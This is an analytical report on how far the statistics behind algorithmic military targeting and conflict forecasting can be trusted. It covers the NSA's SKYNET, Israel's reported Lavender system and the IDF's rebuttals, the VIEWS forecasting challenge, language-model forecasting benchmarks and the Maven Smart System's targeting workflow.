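One of the results shows how a false positive can arise. Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. The NSA's slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who travels to meet militants may move much like a courier, and phone records do not show why someone travelled.

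Nobody has publicly tied a strike to a Skynet score. The Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a commentary that cites a former NSA and CIA director's remark that "we kill people based on metadata", but the remark is about American practice in general. SC Magazine thought the claim of thousands of deaths was probably wrong. Nadibaidze and colleagues repeat reports that the scores informed drone strikes, but the slides cover only a preliminary experiment.

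### Lavender: what the officers described

Lavender is the best-known system said to have scored a population and supplied targets for strikes. Abraham (2024) first described it in *‘Lavender’*, published by the Israel-based +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner site, Local Call. The article relies mainly on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed when Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza and has a military wing, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

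The officers told Abraham that in earlier wars the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and intelligence staff built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October it decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be attacked at home. The list would grow from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, and the army had not routinely tracked junior members before the war.

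The Lavender system was meant to find militants. It used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It had learned from data on known members. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, does not name Lavender but gives examples of what might raise a person's rating in such a system, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or changing address often. Civilians displaced by war also change phones and addresses often.

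In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) call Lavender's method positive-unlabelled learning. The software is given some confirmed members and a large population whose membership is unknown, and it rates everyone by how closely they resemble the confirmed members. Rehak, a computer scientist, cites journalists' investigations for the data involved, so the interview does not independently confirm how Lavender works. If the description is right, turning the ratings into probabilities would be difficult.

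Suppose the files contain 3,000 confirmed members. A model trained to pick them out of the population estimates how likely a person is to be in the files. If there are 30,000 members and the known ones are a random tenth of them, a man with a 0.08 chance of being in the files has a 0.8 chance of being a member. If there are only 15,000 members, the same man has a 0.4 chance of being one. So the developers would need to know how many members there are, which is part of what the army was trying to find out. The known members would also have to resemble the unknown ones, which is doubtful if the army had mostly tracked senior people and was now looking for junior ones.

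Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly sampled selections by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a rating.

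According to the officers, the only remaining identity check for junior targets was to confirm that the person was a man. B. did this in about 20 seconds, sometimes by listening to a voice. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The check would remove women whom the system had marked by mistake, but none of the wrongly marked men.

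B. also said that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at the staff to bring more. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay strongly critical of the war, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of similar pressure from Prime Minister Netanyahu. Two days into the war, he reportedly asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. These figures include targets of every kind, so they are evidence of the demand for targets but don't show how many came from Lavender.

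Two other systems worked alongside Lavender. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings as targets instead of people, and The Conversation cites a report that it did so "almost automatically". Rehak says much less is known about it. "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the lists and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home, where the army would then bomb him. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. People whom Lavender had wrongly marked could end up in the tracking system too.

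Nobody outside the army knows how many people died because of a Lavender rating. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number attacked, and the officers disagree about the timing. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said the use of Lavender's lists was approved about two weeks into the war, and one said the expansion to tens of thousands of names came even later.

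### What did the "10% error" measure?

The reported error of 10% cannot be a false-positive rate. If Lavender had wrongly marked 10% of even one million civilians, it would have marked 100,000 of them, far more than the 37,000 people on the list. The staff checked people whom the system had already selected, so they measured precision. If precision really was 90%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. They would make up roughly 0.16% of Gaza's population, which is close to Skynet's first false-positive rate of 0.18%. Skynet's precision would have been far lower because couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders are much rarer in Pakistan than Hamas fighters are in Gaza.

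A sample of several hundred is large enough to be useful. With 300 cases, an accuracy figure of 90% would have a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points either way, which means between 2,400 and 5,000 people wrongly marked. The more serious doubts are about what the checkers counted as correct.

Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10% as people outside its military wing. The two groups differ greatly in Gaza, because Hamas also ran the police and the civil service. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. If 90 of every 100 people marked were affiliated with Hamas, but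 20 of those 90 were police clerks, rescue workers or others outside the military wing, the system would be 90% accurate at finding affiliates but only 70% accurate at finding members of the military wing.

The sample also measures precision for only one threshold at one time. Suppose the army checked a list of 20,000 people and found that 90% were members. Suppose it then lowered the threshold, which added 17,000 people, half of them members. The precision of the full list would be about 72%, and the 90% figure would no longer apply to it.

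B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, who then died in his place. Checkers would have counted these cases as correct if they only asked whether the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas.

B. nevertheless defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The argument is reasonable because people under that kind of strain make mistakes too. Settling it would require comparing Lavender's errors with those of human analysts on similar cases, and no such comparison is public.

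### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. In 2024 they told +972 and Local Call that such tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that every target is lawful. In a reply to *The Guardian*, the IDF said they use no artificial intelligence that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. They described what reporters called a system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and said that being in it did not make anyone eligible for attack.

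In the same reply, the IDF say that analysts check each proposed target against international law and the IDF's own, tighter restrictions. Commanders then, they say, weigh expected military advantage against expected civilian harm for each strike, rather than by category, and staff choose a munition to suit the target and its surroundings. The IDF rejected "outright" the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

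The dispute revived in September 2026 with the documentary *'NAZA'*, which Abraham and Szor (2026) present as the testimony of those responsible for killing civilians. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The IDF answered that only people select and approve strikes, and that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served.

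The IDF issued a more detailed rebuttal on 1 October. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that the IDF now discussed Lavender by name and called it "a database that assists intelligence analysts". The IDF said that authorised intelligence officers identify targets, other specialists plan the strikes and operational commanders decide, and that its reviews had covered hundreds of incidents during the fighting. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) adds the IDF's arguments that the witnesses had seen only the early, intelligence stages of a longer process, and that the film offered no directives or records and no dates or places for the strikes it described. The IDF had not received a copy of the film and relied on a representative who attended a screening.

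The argument about early stages has some merit, since an intelligence officer may never see a planner cancel a strike. It is a weaker answer to claims about how a name got onto the list, because these officers say they worked at that stage.

The table sets the main claims about Lavender against their basis and the IDF's reply.

| Claim | Basis | IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software rates people by their likeness to known militants | Anonymous officers, plus a recorded lecture on a similar system | In 2024, denied using AI that identifies operatives; in 2026, called Lavender a database that assists analysts |
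| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | Denies that such a kill list exists |
| A sample check found 90% accuracy | Anonymous officers | Gives no accuracy figure in these replies |
| Officers checked only that a junior target was male | Anonymous officers, chiefly B. | Directives require an independent check by an analyst |
| Staff lowered the threshold when targets ran short | B. | Only authorised intelligence officers identify targets |

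The best evidence that does not depend on an anonymous witness is a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav". The colonel described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that the army had used it in 2021 and that staff "rank the results and determine the threshold". This account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement a year later that it had no such AI. But the colonel also insisted that people make the final decisions, and the passages Abraham quotes do not mention Lavender.

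Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the IDF mostly describe what their directives require, while the officers describe what they did. A directive can require an independent check even if an officer spends only 20 seconds on it. In an interview for +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that he wants at least three sources, and often four or five, for a claim that rests only on testimony. That makes it less likely that a single source invented a claim, although the published article quotes only B. on the moving threshold. The 2026 film adds witnesses, but it comes from the same reporter, so it is not a separate investigation.

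Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. Logs of how long each reviewer spent on a name, and how many names reviewers rejected, would settle much of the argument.

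### What sampling would it take to know?

To measure the precision of a list like Lavender's, the army would first have to decide whether a police officer or a former fighter counts as a member. Checkers would then draw names from the list at random and judge each one without seeing the software's rating, using evidence the software had not used. If the software flagged a man because of his phone contacts and a checker confirms he is a member from the same contacts, the check adds almost nothing.

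Reviewers would need separate samples of people just above the threshold, where errors are likely to be most common, and new samples whenever someone lowers the threshold or retrains the model. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of the people flagged are wrongly flagged, they would need to check about 300 of them at random and find no errors.

Finding out how many members the system misses takes far more work. In the invented territory, the first classifier leaves 924,500 people unflagged, and 3,000 of them are members. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged people would contain only about three members.

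Some cases will have no clear answer. Suppose that out of 300 people flagged, checkers confirm that 240 are members and 10 are not, and cannot decide about the other 50. If they leave out the undecided cases, they will report a precision of 96%. The true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 80%, if none of the 50 are members, to 97%, if all of them are.

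## How well can machines forecast attacks and other conflict events?

Forecasts are easier to check than ratings of people, and researchers have publicly documented how well software forecasts armed conflict. The best models beat simple rules, often by a small margin, and are better at predicting where violence will continue than where it will newly break out. Armed forces have published no comparable record for their own systems. Language models now roughly match expert forecasters on general questions about world events, but that is weak evidence that they can forecast attacks on a particular district or base.

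### From ICEWS to VIEWS

In 2007 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). Its software turned news reports into records of who did what to whom. Its models combined these records with economic and political data to estimate how likely each country was to have a rebellion, an insurgency or another crisis. In 2012 EMBERS, a project led by Virginia Tech and funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began using tweets, blogs, news and economic data to forecast civil unrest in Latin America. EMBERS issued its warnings before the events, and MITRE, an outside organization, scored them.

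The main public system today is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It forecasts how many people will die each month in fighting that involves a government. It does this for every country and for squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East. Even the forecasts for squares are coarse compared with what a commander might need, such as a forecast for one district over the next 48 hours.

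The VIEWS team also invited other researchers to compete at this task, under rules described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024, and the organisers stored them securely until the outcomes were known, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), a paper about one of the entries. PRIO (2024) put all the forecasts on a public dashboard, so no team could withdraw a bad one unnoticed.

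For each square and month, a team could submit up to 1,000 possible death tolls. If 950 of 1,000 are zero, the forecast gives a 5% chance of any deaths. A single average would not show this, because an average of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120, which would call for very different preparations in the area.

### How the challenge scores a forecast

Accuracy is a poor measure when violence is rare, just as it is when fighters are rare in a population. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), which describes an entry from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, reports that from 1990 to 2017, fewer than 0.4% of the monthly records for these squares contained any deaths. The 13,110 squares produce about 157,000 records a year, so at a rate of 0.4%, about 630 would be violent.

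A model that never warns is right 99.6% of the time. A model that issued 1,000 warnings and caught 400 of the 630 violent cases would have 600 false alarms and 230 misses, so it would be right 99.5% of the time. It would score slightly lower on accuracy than the model that never warns, despite catching nearly two thirds of the violent cases.

The length of the forecast period also matters, because a square is much more likely to have at least one death in a whole year than in a single month. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counted 1,168 squares, or 8.9%, with at least one death in the 12 months from August 2024.

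The challenge's main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that the death toll will be x or lower. H(x) is the probability a perfect forecast would have given, which is 0 for every x below the actual toll and 1 for every x at or above it. The formula squares the difference between F(x) and H(x) and adds up the results over all values of x, so lower scores are better. If a team forecasts a single number, the score is the absolute difference between that number and the actual toll.

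Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of ten deaths, so F(x) is 0.9 between zero and ten. If nobody dies, the gap is 0.1 over a range of ten, and the score is 0.1² × 10, or 0.1. If ten people die, the gap is 0.9 over the same range, and the score is 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. A model that always forecasts zero would score 0 if nobody died and 10 if ten people did.

If the right probability is 10%, the careful forecast averages 0.9 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 8.1), and the always-zero model averages 1.0. So even a perfectly calibrated forecast may beat the always-zero model by only 10% on this measure.

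### How far the best models beat simple rules

In Mittermaier and colleagues' main model, a classifier estimates the probability of any deaths in a square, and a second model, trained only on violent cases, estimates how many there would be. The table compares the combined model's scores in six test years with those of three simple rules. "Always zero" always forecasts no deaths. "Recent local history" treats the past year's monthly tolls in a square and its neighbours as the range of possible outcomes. "Last value" takes the most recent toll and adds random variation.

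| Year | Munich model | Always zero | Recent local history | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.386 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.144 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.165 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.970 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.131 | 1.457 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.250 | 9.750 |

The Munich model had the best score every year. Its score was 10 to 13% better than that of a constant forecast of zero in the first three years, but only 1 to 2% better in 2021 and 2022, and 4% better in 2023. It beat a forecast based on recent local history by less than half a percent in 2021 and 2022. Scores from different years are not comparable because they rise and fall almost exactly with the number of people killed.

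The last-value rule, which is much like a commander assuming that next month will resemble this one, failed badly in 2023. Its data ended in October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was extremely deadly. The two sides signed a truce the next month, so the rule probably carried October's death toll forward through a year of much less fighting.

Mittermaier and colleagues simulated forecasts of varying quality and concluded that such small gaps in score probably reflect sizeable differences between models. Their models also clearly beat the simple rules in a comparison limited to countries and years with some violence. In the VIEWS team's evaluation of the live forecasts for 2024–25, the Munich entry ranked first among the forecasts for squares. This ranking is better evidence than the table because nobody could have adjusted the models to fit events that had not happened yet.

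### Why new outbreaks are harder

Recent violence is usually the strongest predictor of further violence. Other causes of conflict, such as poverty, change too slowly to show which month fighting will start, and many countries lack up-to-date local figures on them. Models therefore have little evidence for predicting when violence will break out in a place that has been peaceful for years. Hegre and colleagues report that in an earlier VIEWS competition to forecast changes in death tolls, even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in peaceful places. Most entries scored worse than a model that always predicted no change.

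The Munich model's errors fit this pattern. For a square in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the possible tolls the model generated were zero, but a significant number of people died there. Many of its false alarms were in quiet squares close to active fighting. It was better at predicting where deaths would occur than when, and its forecasts for a given square rarely rose and fell with the actual toll.

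*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example of two models' forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares reached that level. Its map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. ShapeFinder, which matches the current sequence of deaths to similar past ones, forecast eight such squares. However, the paper promotes ShapeFinder, and those eight squares may not include the seven that reached that level.

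Forecasts of outbreaks are also hard to act on because outbreaks are rare. Suppose 12,000 quiet squares each have a one in 1,000 chance of a first attack in any month, so about 12 will have one. Even if an impressive model could pick out squares with ten times the usual risk, about 99 of every 100 it picked would stay quiet that month. A government might use such a list to decide where to send monitors, but the list would be a poor reason to send troops to every square on it and would not justify bombing any of them.

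Forecasts about a war already under way deal with more frequent events. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests language models on whether deaths over the next 14 days will exceed 130% of a two-week baseline. This happened in 21% of 310 test cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. A forecaster who gave 0.21 every time would have a Brier score of about 0.17, so a useful system has to score lower.

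Under this definition, a rise from 10 deaths to 14 counts as escalation, but a rise from 1,000 to 1,250 does not. A commander who sees only "escalation: 70%" might well assume that 250 more deaths would count and four more would not.

### When a warning changes the outcome

People forecast violence partly to prevent it, and a forecast that helps prevent an attack can look wrong afterwards. Suppose a system correctly gives each of 100 outposts a 0.8 probability of attack if its defences stay as they are. Commanders reinforce all of them, and the enemy attacks only 40. The system looks badly overconfident because it forecast 80 attacks, but the warnings may have prevented the other 40.

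Retraining can make this worse. If engineers add the 40 attacks to the training data without recording the reinforcements, the model will estimate a 40% risk from the same warning signs. Commanders might then stop reinforcing, and the risk would return to 80%.

Acting on a forecast can also make it look right when it was wrong. If a patrol goes to a district because of a forecast and starts a firefight there, the incident log may list the firefight as the predicted attack. More patrols will find more weapons and hear more shots, which adds incidents to the district's record and raises its next forecast.

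Opponents also adapt. A group that attacks at dawn may switch to dusk once it notices that patrols always arrive at dawn, and the model will keep forecasting dawn attacks until its data include enough dusk attacks. The group might also stage preparations in one valley to draw troops away from another. Forecasts don't change the weather, so a good record in weather forecasting is little evidence of how long a conflict model will stay accurate.

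Staff can reduce this problem by recording what they did after each forecast and what action the forecast assumed. Comparing warnings that commanders acted on with those they ignored helps only a little, because commanders tend to act on the most serious ones. Assigning extra patrols at random among places with the same forecast risk would be a fairer test, but commanders may refuse to do this when lives are at stake, even if they have too few patrols for every place.

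### Forecasting systems in military hands

Ukraine's defence ministry announced in September 2026 that several combat units were testing SPECTR, a platform for analysing battlefield data. The developer is A1, an AI centre the ministry set up in March 2026 with British government support. According to the ministry's statement, quoted in KP.UA's *ШІ прогнозуватиме дії ворога*, SPECTR is meant to process information, find patterns, recommend courses of action and help predict the enemy's actions. It should also work within the forces' existing software and keep their data in a protected environment.

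The ministry's description is too general to show which data SPECTR uses for forecasts or whether it produces probabilities. In the Ukrainian news agency УНН's report *Прогнозуватиме дії противника* (2026), A1 head Danylo Tsvok describes SPECTR as, in effect, an operating system for waging war. Neither report gives test results.

In October 2026, the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) presented a more specific system, "Model No. 13", which forecasts Russian drone attacks near the front line. NATO's Allied Command Transformation developed it with Ukraine's armed forces. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Україна і НАТО розробили АІ-моделі для прогнозування атак БпЛА* (2026), an article in a Ukrainian technology magazine, the model uses earlier data, the weather and the current battlefield situation to predict the attacks' intensity, areas, time windows and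 drone types. A companion tool, "Model No. 32", rules out infeasible artillery plans and ranks the rest.

The developers say they have checked Model No. 13 on real data and that it is ready to go into the Ukrainian forces' situational awareness systems. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports a test on real data. The published descriptions include no error rates or comparison with a simpler method. A test on "real data" could use old records, possibly from the same weeks as the training data, or live forecasts.

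Because drone attacks are so common on a busy stretch of front, it would be important to compare Model No. 13 with a simple forecast. In a hypothetical sector attacked by drones on 28 days out of 30, a model that forecasts an attack every day is right 93% of the time, but the troops learn nothing new from it. The useful test is whether Model No. 13 predicts the number, hour and type of drones better than a forecast that repeats the previous week's attacks, especially in weeks when Russia changes its tactics.

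Ukraine has good reason to keep detailed results secret, since Russia could use them to learn where the model fails. But it could publish the model's overall score, with a simple rule's score for comparison, without revealing those weaknesses.

### Claims to have foreseen an invasion

Some companies advertise much more dramatic successes. Rhombus Power, a US defence contractor, has said that its software predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. That may be true, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that the software is generally accurate.

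Suppose a company watches 40 tense borders and gives each an 80% probability of invasion. One invasion happens. The company can truthfully say that it predicted the invasion with 80% certainty, but its Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.63. Someone who gave every border a probability of zero would have scored 0.025. Without seeing the other 39 forecasts, a customer cannot tell whether the company forecasts well.

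The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, describes a Rhombus planning platform on its page *Quantitative Augmentation of Enterprise-Level Decision Making*. The platform produced three times as many viable options and cut the time needed from three weeks to a day. These figures measure the speed and quantity of planning options, so they don't show how accurately the company's software forecasts conflict events.

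A customer who wanted to verify a claim like this could ask for:

- forecasts recorded in advance, each with a defined event, place, period and probability, and held by someone who could not alter them;
- the complete list of forecasts, with false alarms, and a separate list of the invasions and attacks that the company failed to forecast;
- a comparison with simple baselines, such as the rate of past invasions, and with what government analysts and the press were already predicting on the same date.

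Vendors may offer a backtest, in which they run today's software on past events. Information from after those events can easily leak into the test. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) calls this a persistent problem in geopolitical forecasting, and cites evidence that telling a language model to pretend it does not know an outcome does not reliably work. For example, if a model was trained on reports of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a backtest cannot show that it would have predicted the invasion from what was known in October 2021.

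*AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a backtest on 177 questions in which a language model appeared to beat a human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.093 against 0.095. The researchers had recalibrated the model's answers but not the crowd's, and before recalibration the model scored 0.100, worse than the crowd. Its search tool may also have found articles written after the forecast date, because search engines sometimes date pages wrongly.

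### Language models against expert forecasters

Live tournaments avoid most of these problems because nobody knows the answers yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the top model was well behind the superforecasters in some subjects, such as economics and business, where its Brier score was 0.224 and theirs was 0.134.

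By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often concern one-off events.

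Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute compares them with today's models by statistical extrapolation. The institute acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time.

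Dominus (2026) argues in *The Copier Line* that a high score on the market questions may come largely from copying the market's price, which forecasters can see and which is already a good forecast. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, including Cassi and the superforecasters, and none had reliably beaten that price. An attack on a particular outpost has no market price to copy.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has more recent human forecasts. In its tournaments, bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. For a yes-or-no question, it scores the bots against the professionals as

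100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of top bots scored −20. That is like giving 0.49 to something that happened when the professionals gave it 0.60. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, the bots had closed most of the gap by spring 2026, scoring −1.25 on 99 questions.

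*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a latest score of −0.26, a difference small enough to be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A larger team of all 274 bots scored −12, because the weaker bots made it less accurate.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models can now nearly compete with the best people on social and political questions, after arguing a year earlier that they could not. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results also suggest this. Those results do not show how well models forecast conflict in particular. ForecastBench draws some questions from ACLED, a database of political violence, but the July announcement gives no separate score for them. Metaculus covers 17 subjects, so if the 99 questions were spread evenly, about six would be on geopolitics, far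 too few for a comparison.

There are also reasons to expect worse results on attacks. The best bots rely heavily on searching for current information, and bot makers told Metaculus that the quality of this research limits their forecasts. News coverage of a remote district may be thin, late or false. Attack warnings also need to be revised quickly as reports come in, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites a 2025 study in which language models updated their forecasts too little and inconsistently when given new evidence. Newer models may update better.

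Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens first. A commander considering a strike on a launcher needs two such forecasts, one for the probability of a missile attack if the strike goes ahead and one for the probability if it does not.

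## Where do the numbers enter the targeting process?

Machine outputs can shape a strike long before anyone asks a commander to approve it. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine the reported Israeli systems and argue that such software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, although many people still regard it as a harmless aid.

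The best-documented path from sensor to approval runs through the Maven Smart System, a platform that the US company Palantir built for the US armed forces. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson, and from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who interviewed its users and watched an exercise.

### From drone video to a targeting map

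Project Maven began with the narrow task of searching drone video. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) mentions five people who stared at feeds all day and still missed a lot. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor proposed using computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. For a demonstration, the Pentagon paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project. The deputy defence secretary approved Project Maven in April 2017.

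Google, an early supplier, let its contract lapse after its employees protested. Cukor took a larger idea to Palantir, a digital map of the battlefield on which white dots would mark positions without giving a probability. An officer could click a dot, take its coordinates and target it.

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven platform in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but by 2022 Maven was central to how the corps chose targets.

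### What the platform joins and what the operator sees

The Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications, social media posts and other sources. Bateman and Manson put the latest public count at about 179 data feeds. Blanco (2026) says in *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an Army article about V Corps's use of the system, that commanders work from a map of friendly forces and potential threats instead of reading spreadsheets. In a version that journalists described in 2024, yellow boxes marked possible targets and blue boxes marked friendly forces or no-strike areas.

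More feeds don't always mean more evidence. Suppose an officer thinks a vehicle is equally likely to be a launcher or a lorry, then receives a report that is four times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher than if it is a lorry. The probability that it is a launcher rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 0.94. But if the second report repeats the first because both writers looked at the same drone image, the probability should stay at 0.8. A map that combines 179 feeds may show both reports beside the vehicle as if they were independent.

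### From a detection to an approved target

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study, describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Together with later official statements, it gives a fairly clear picture of the targeting sequence.

1. Computer-vision algorithms highlight images that may show a target.
2. An intelligence analyst looks at each one and accepts or rejects it.
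3. Staff fix the location, remove anything that is not a lawful and valid target, and rank the rest.
4. The software suggests which unit could best strike the target, and with what weapon.
5. The request goes up the chain of command for approval.
6. Once a person approves it, the software sends the target details and the order to fire to the artillery's own control system.
7. Analysts record the damage in the same platform.

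A detection becomes a candidate target at the second step, which can be very quick. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Staff still do much of the targeting work by hand, especially in air campaigns. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET report from July, explains that staff have recently built the prioritised list of air targets mostly in Excel and PowerPoint. Commands hold separate copies, which soon stop matching. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a command with an old copy may still attack it. A single shared list would reduce that risk.

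Planners also phone or message individual air units to find out which aircraft and weapons they have. Matching a weapon to a target still takes experienced people, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software could do it reliably. The air target list normally closes 36 hours before the day of strikes begins, so a location that no one updates will be at least that old when the aircraft take off.

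### Twenty people instead of 2,000

In the most quoted comparison involving Maven, Probasco found that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

The published comparison between the corps's team of 20 and the 2003 cell of 2,000 is good evidence that the software saves a great deal of labour. Without it, staff have to collect images, find matching munitions and pass on requests for permission by hand. But the corps reached this level in exercises, against practice targets, while the 2003 cell was working in a war. The comparison also includes no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the team of 20 misidentified more or fewer targets than the 2,000 did.

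Army leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, with one person on each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Adoption and the Iran campaign

Maven has spread quickly. A 2024 contract was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five of the US military's major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. A month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of these users never handle a target, since the Pentagon also uses the platform for logistics and budgeting.

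NATO bought its own version of Maven in spring 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon announced that Maven would become a programme of record, which gives it an established place in the defence budget.

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is Maven's largest reported use in combat. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The White House says US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Nobody has published how many of those began as a machine detection. Some had probably been on target lists for years, and information about older targets can be out of date. Central Command's preliminary assessment of the strike on a school in Minab, for example, pointed to outdated intelligence maps.

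Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI tools could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Review can still be careful, but only if staff use some of the saved time for checking.

### How accurate are the detections?

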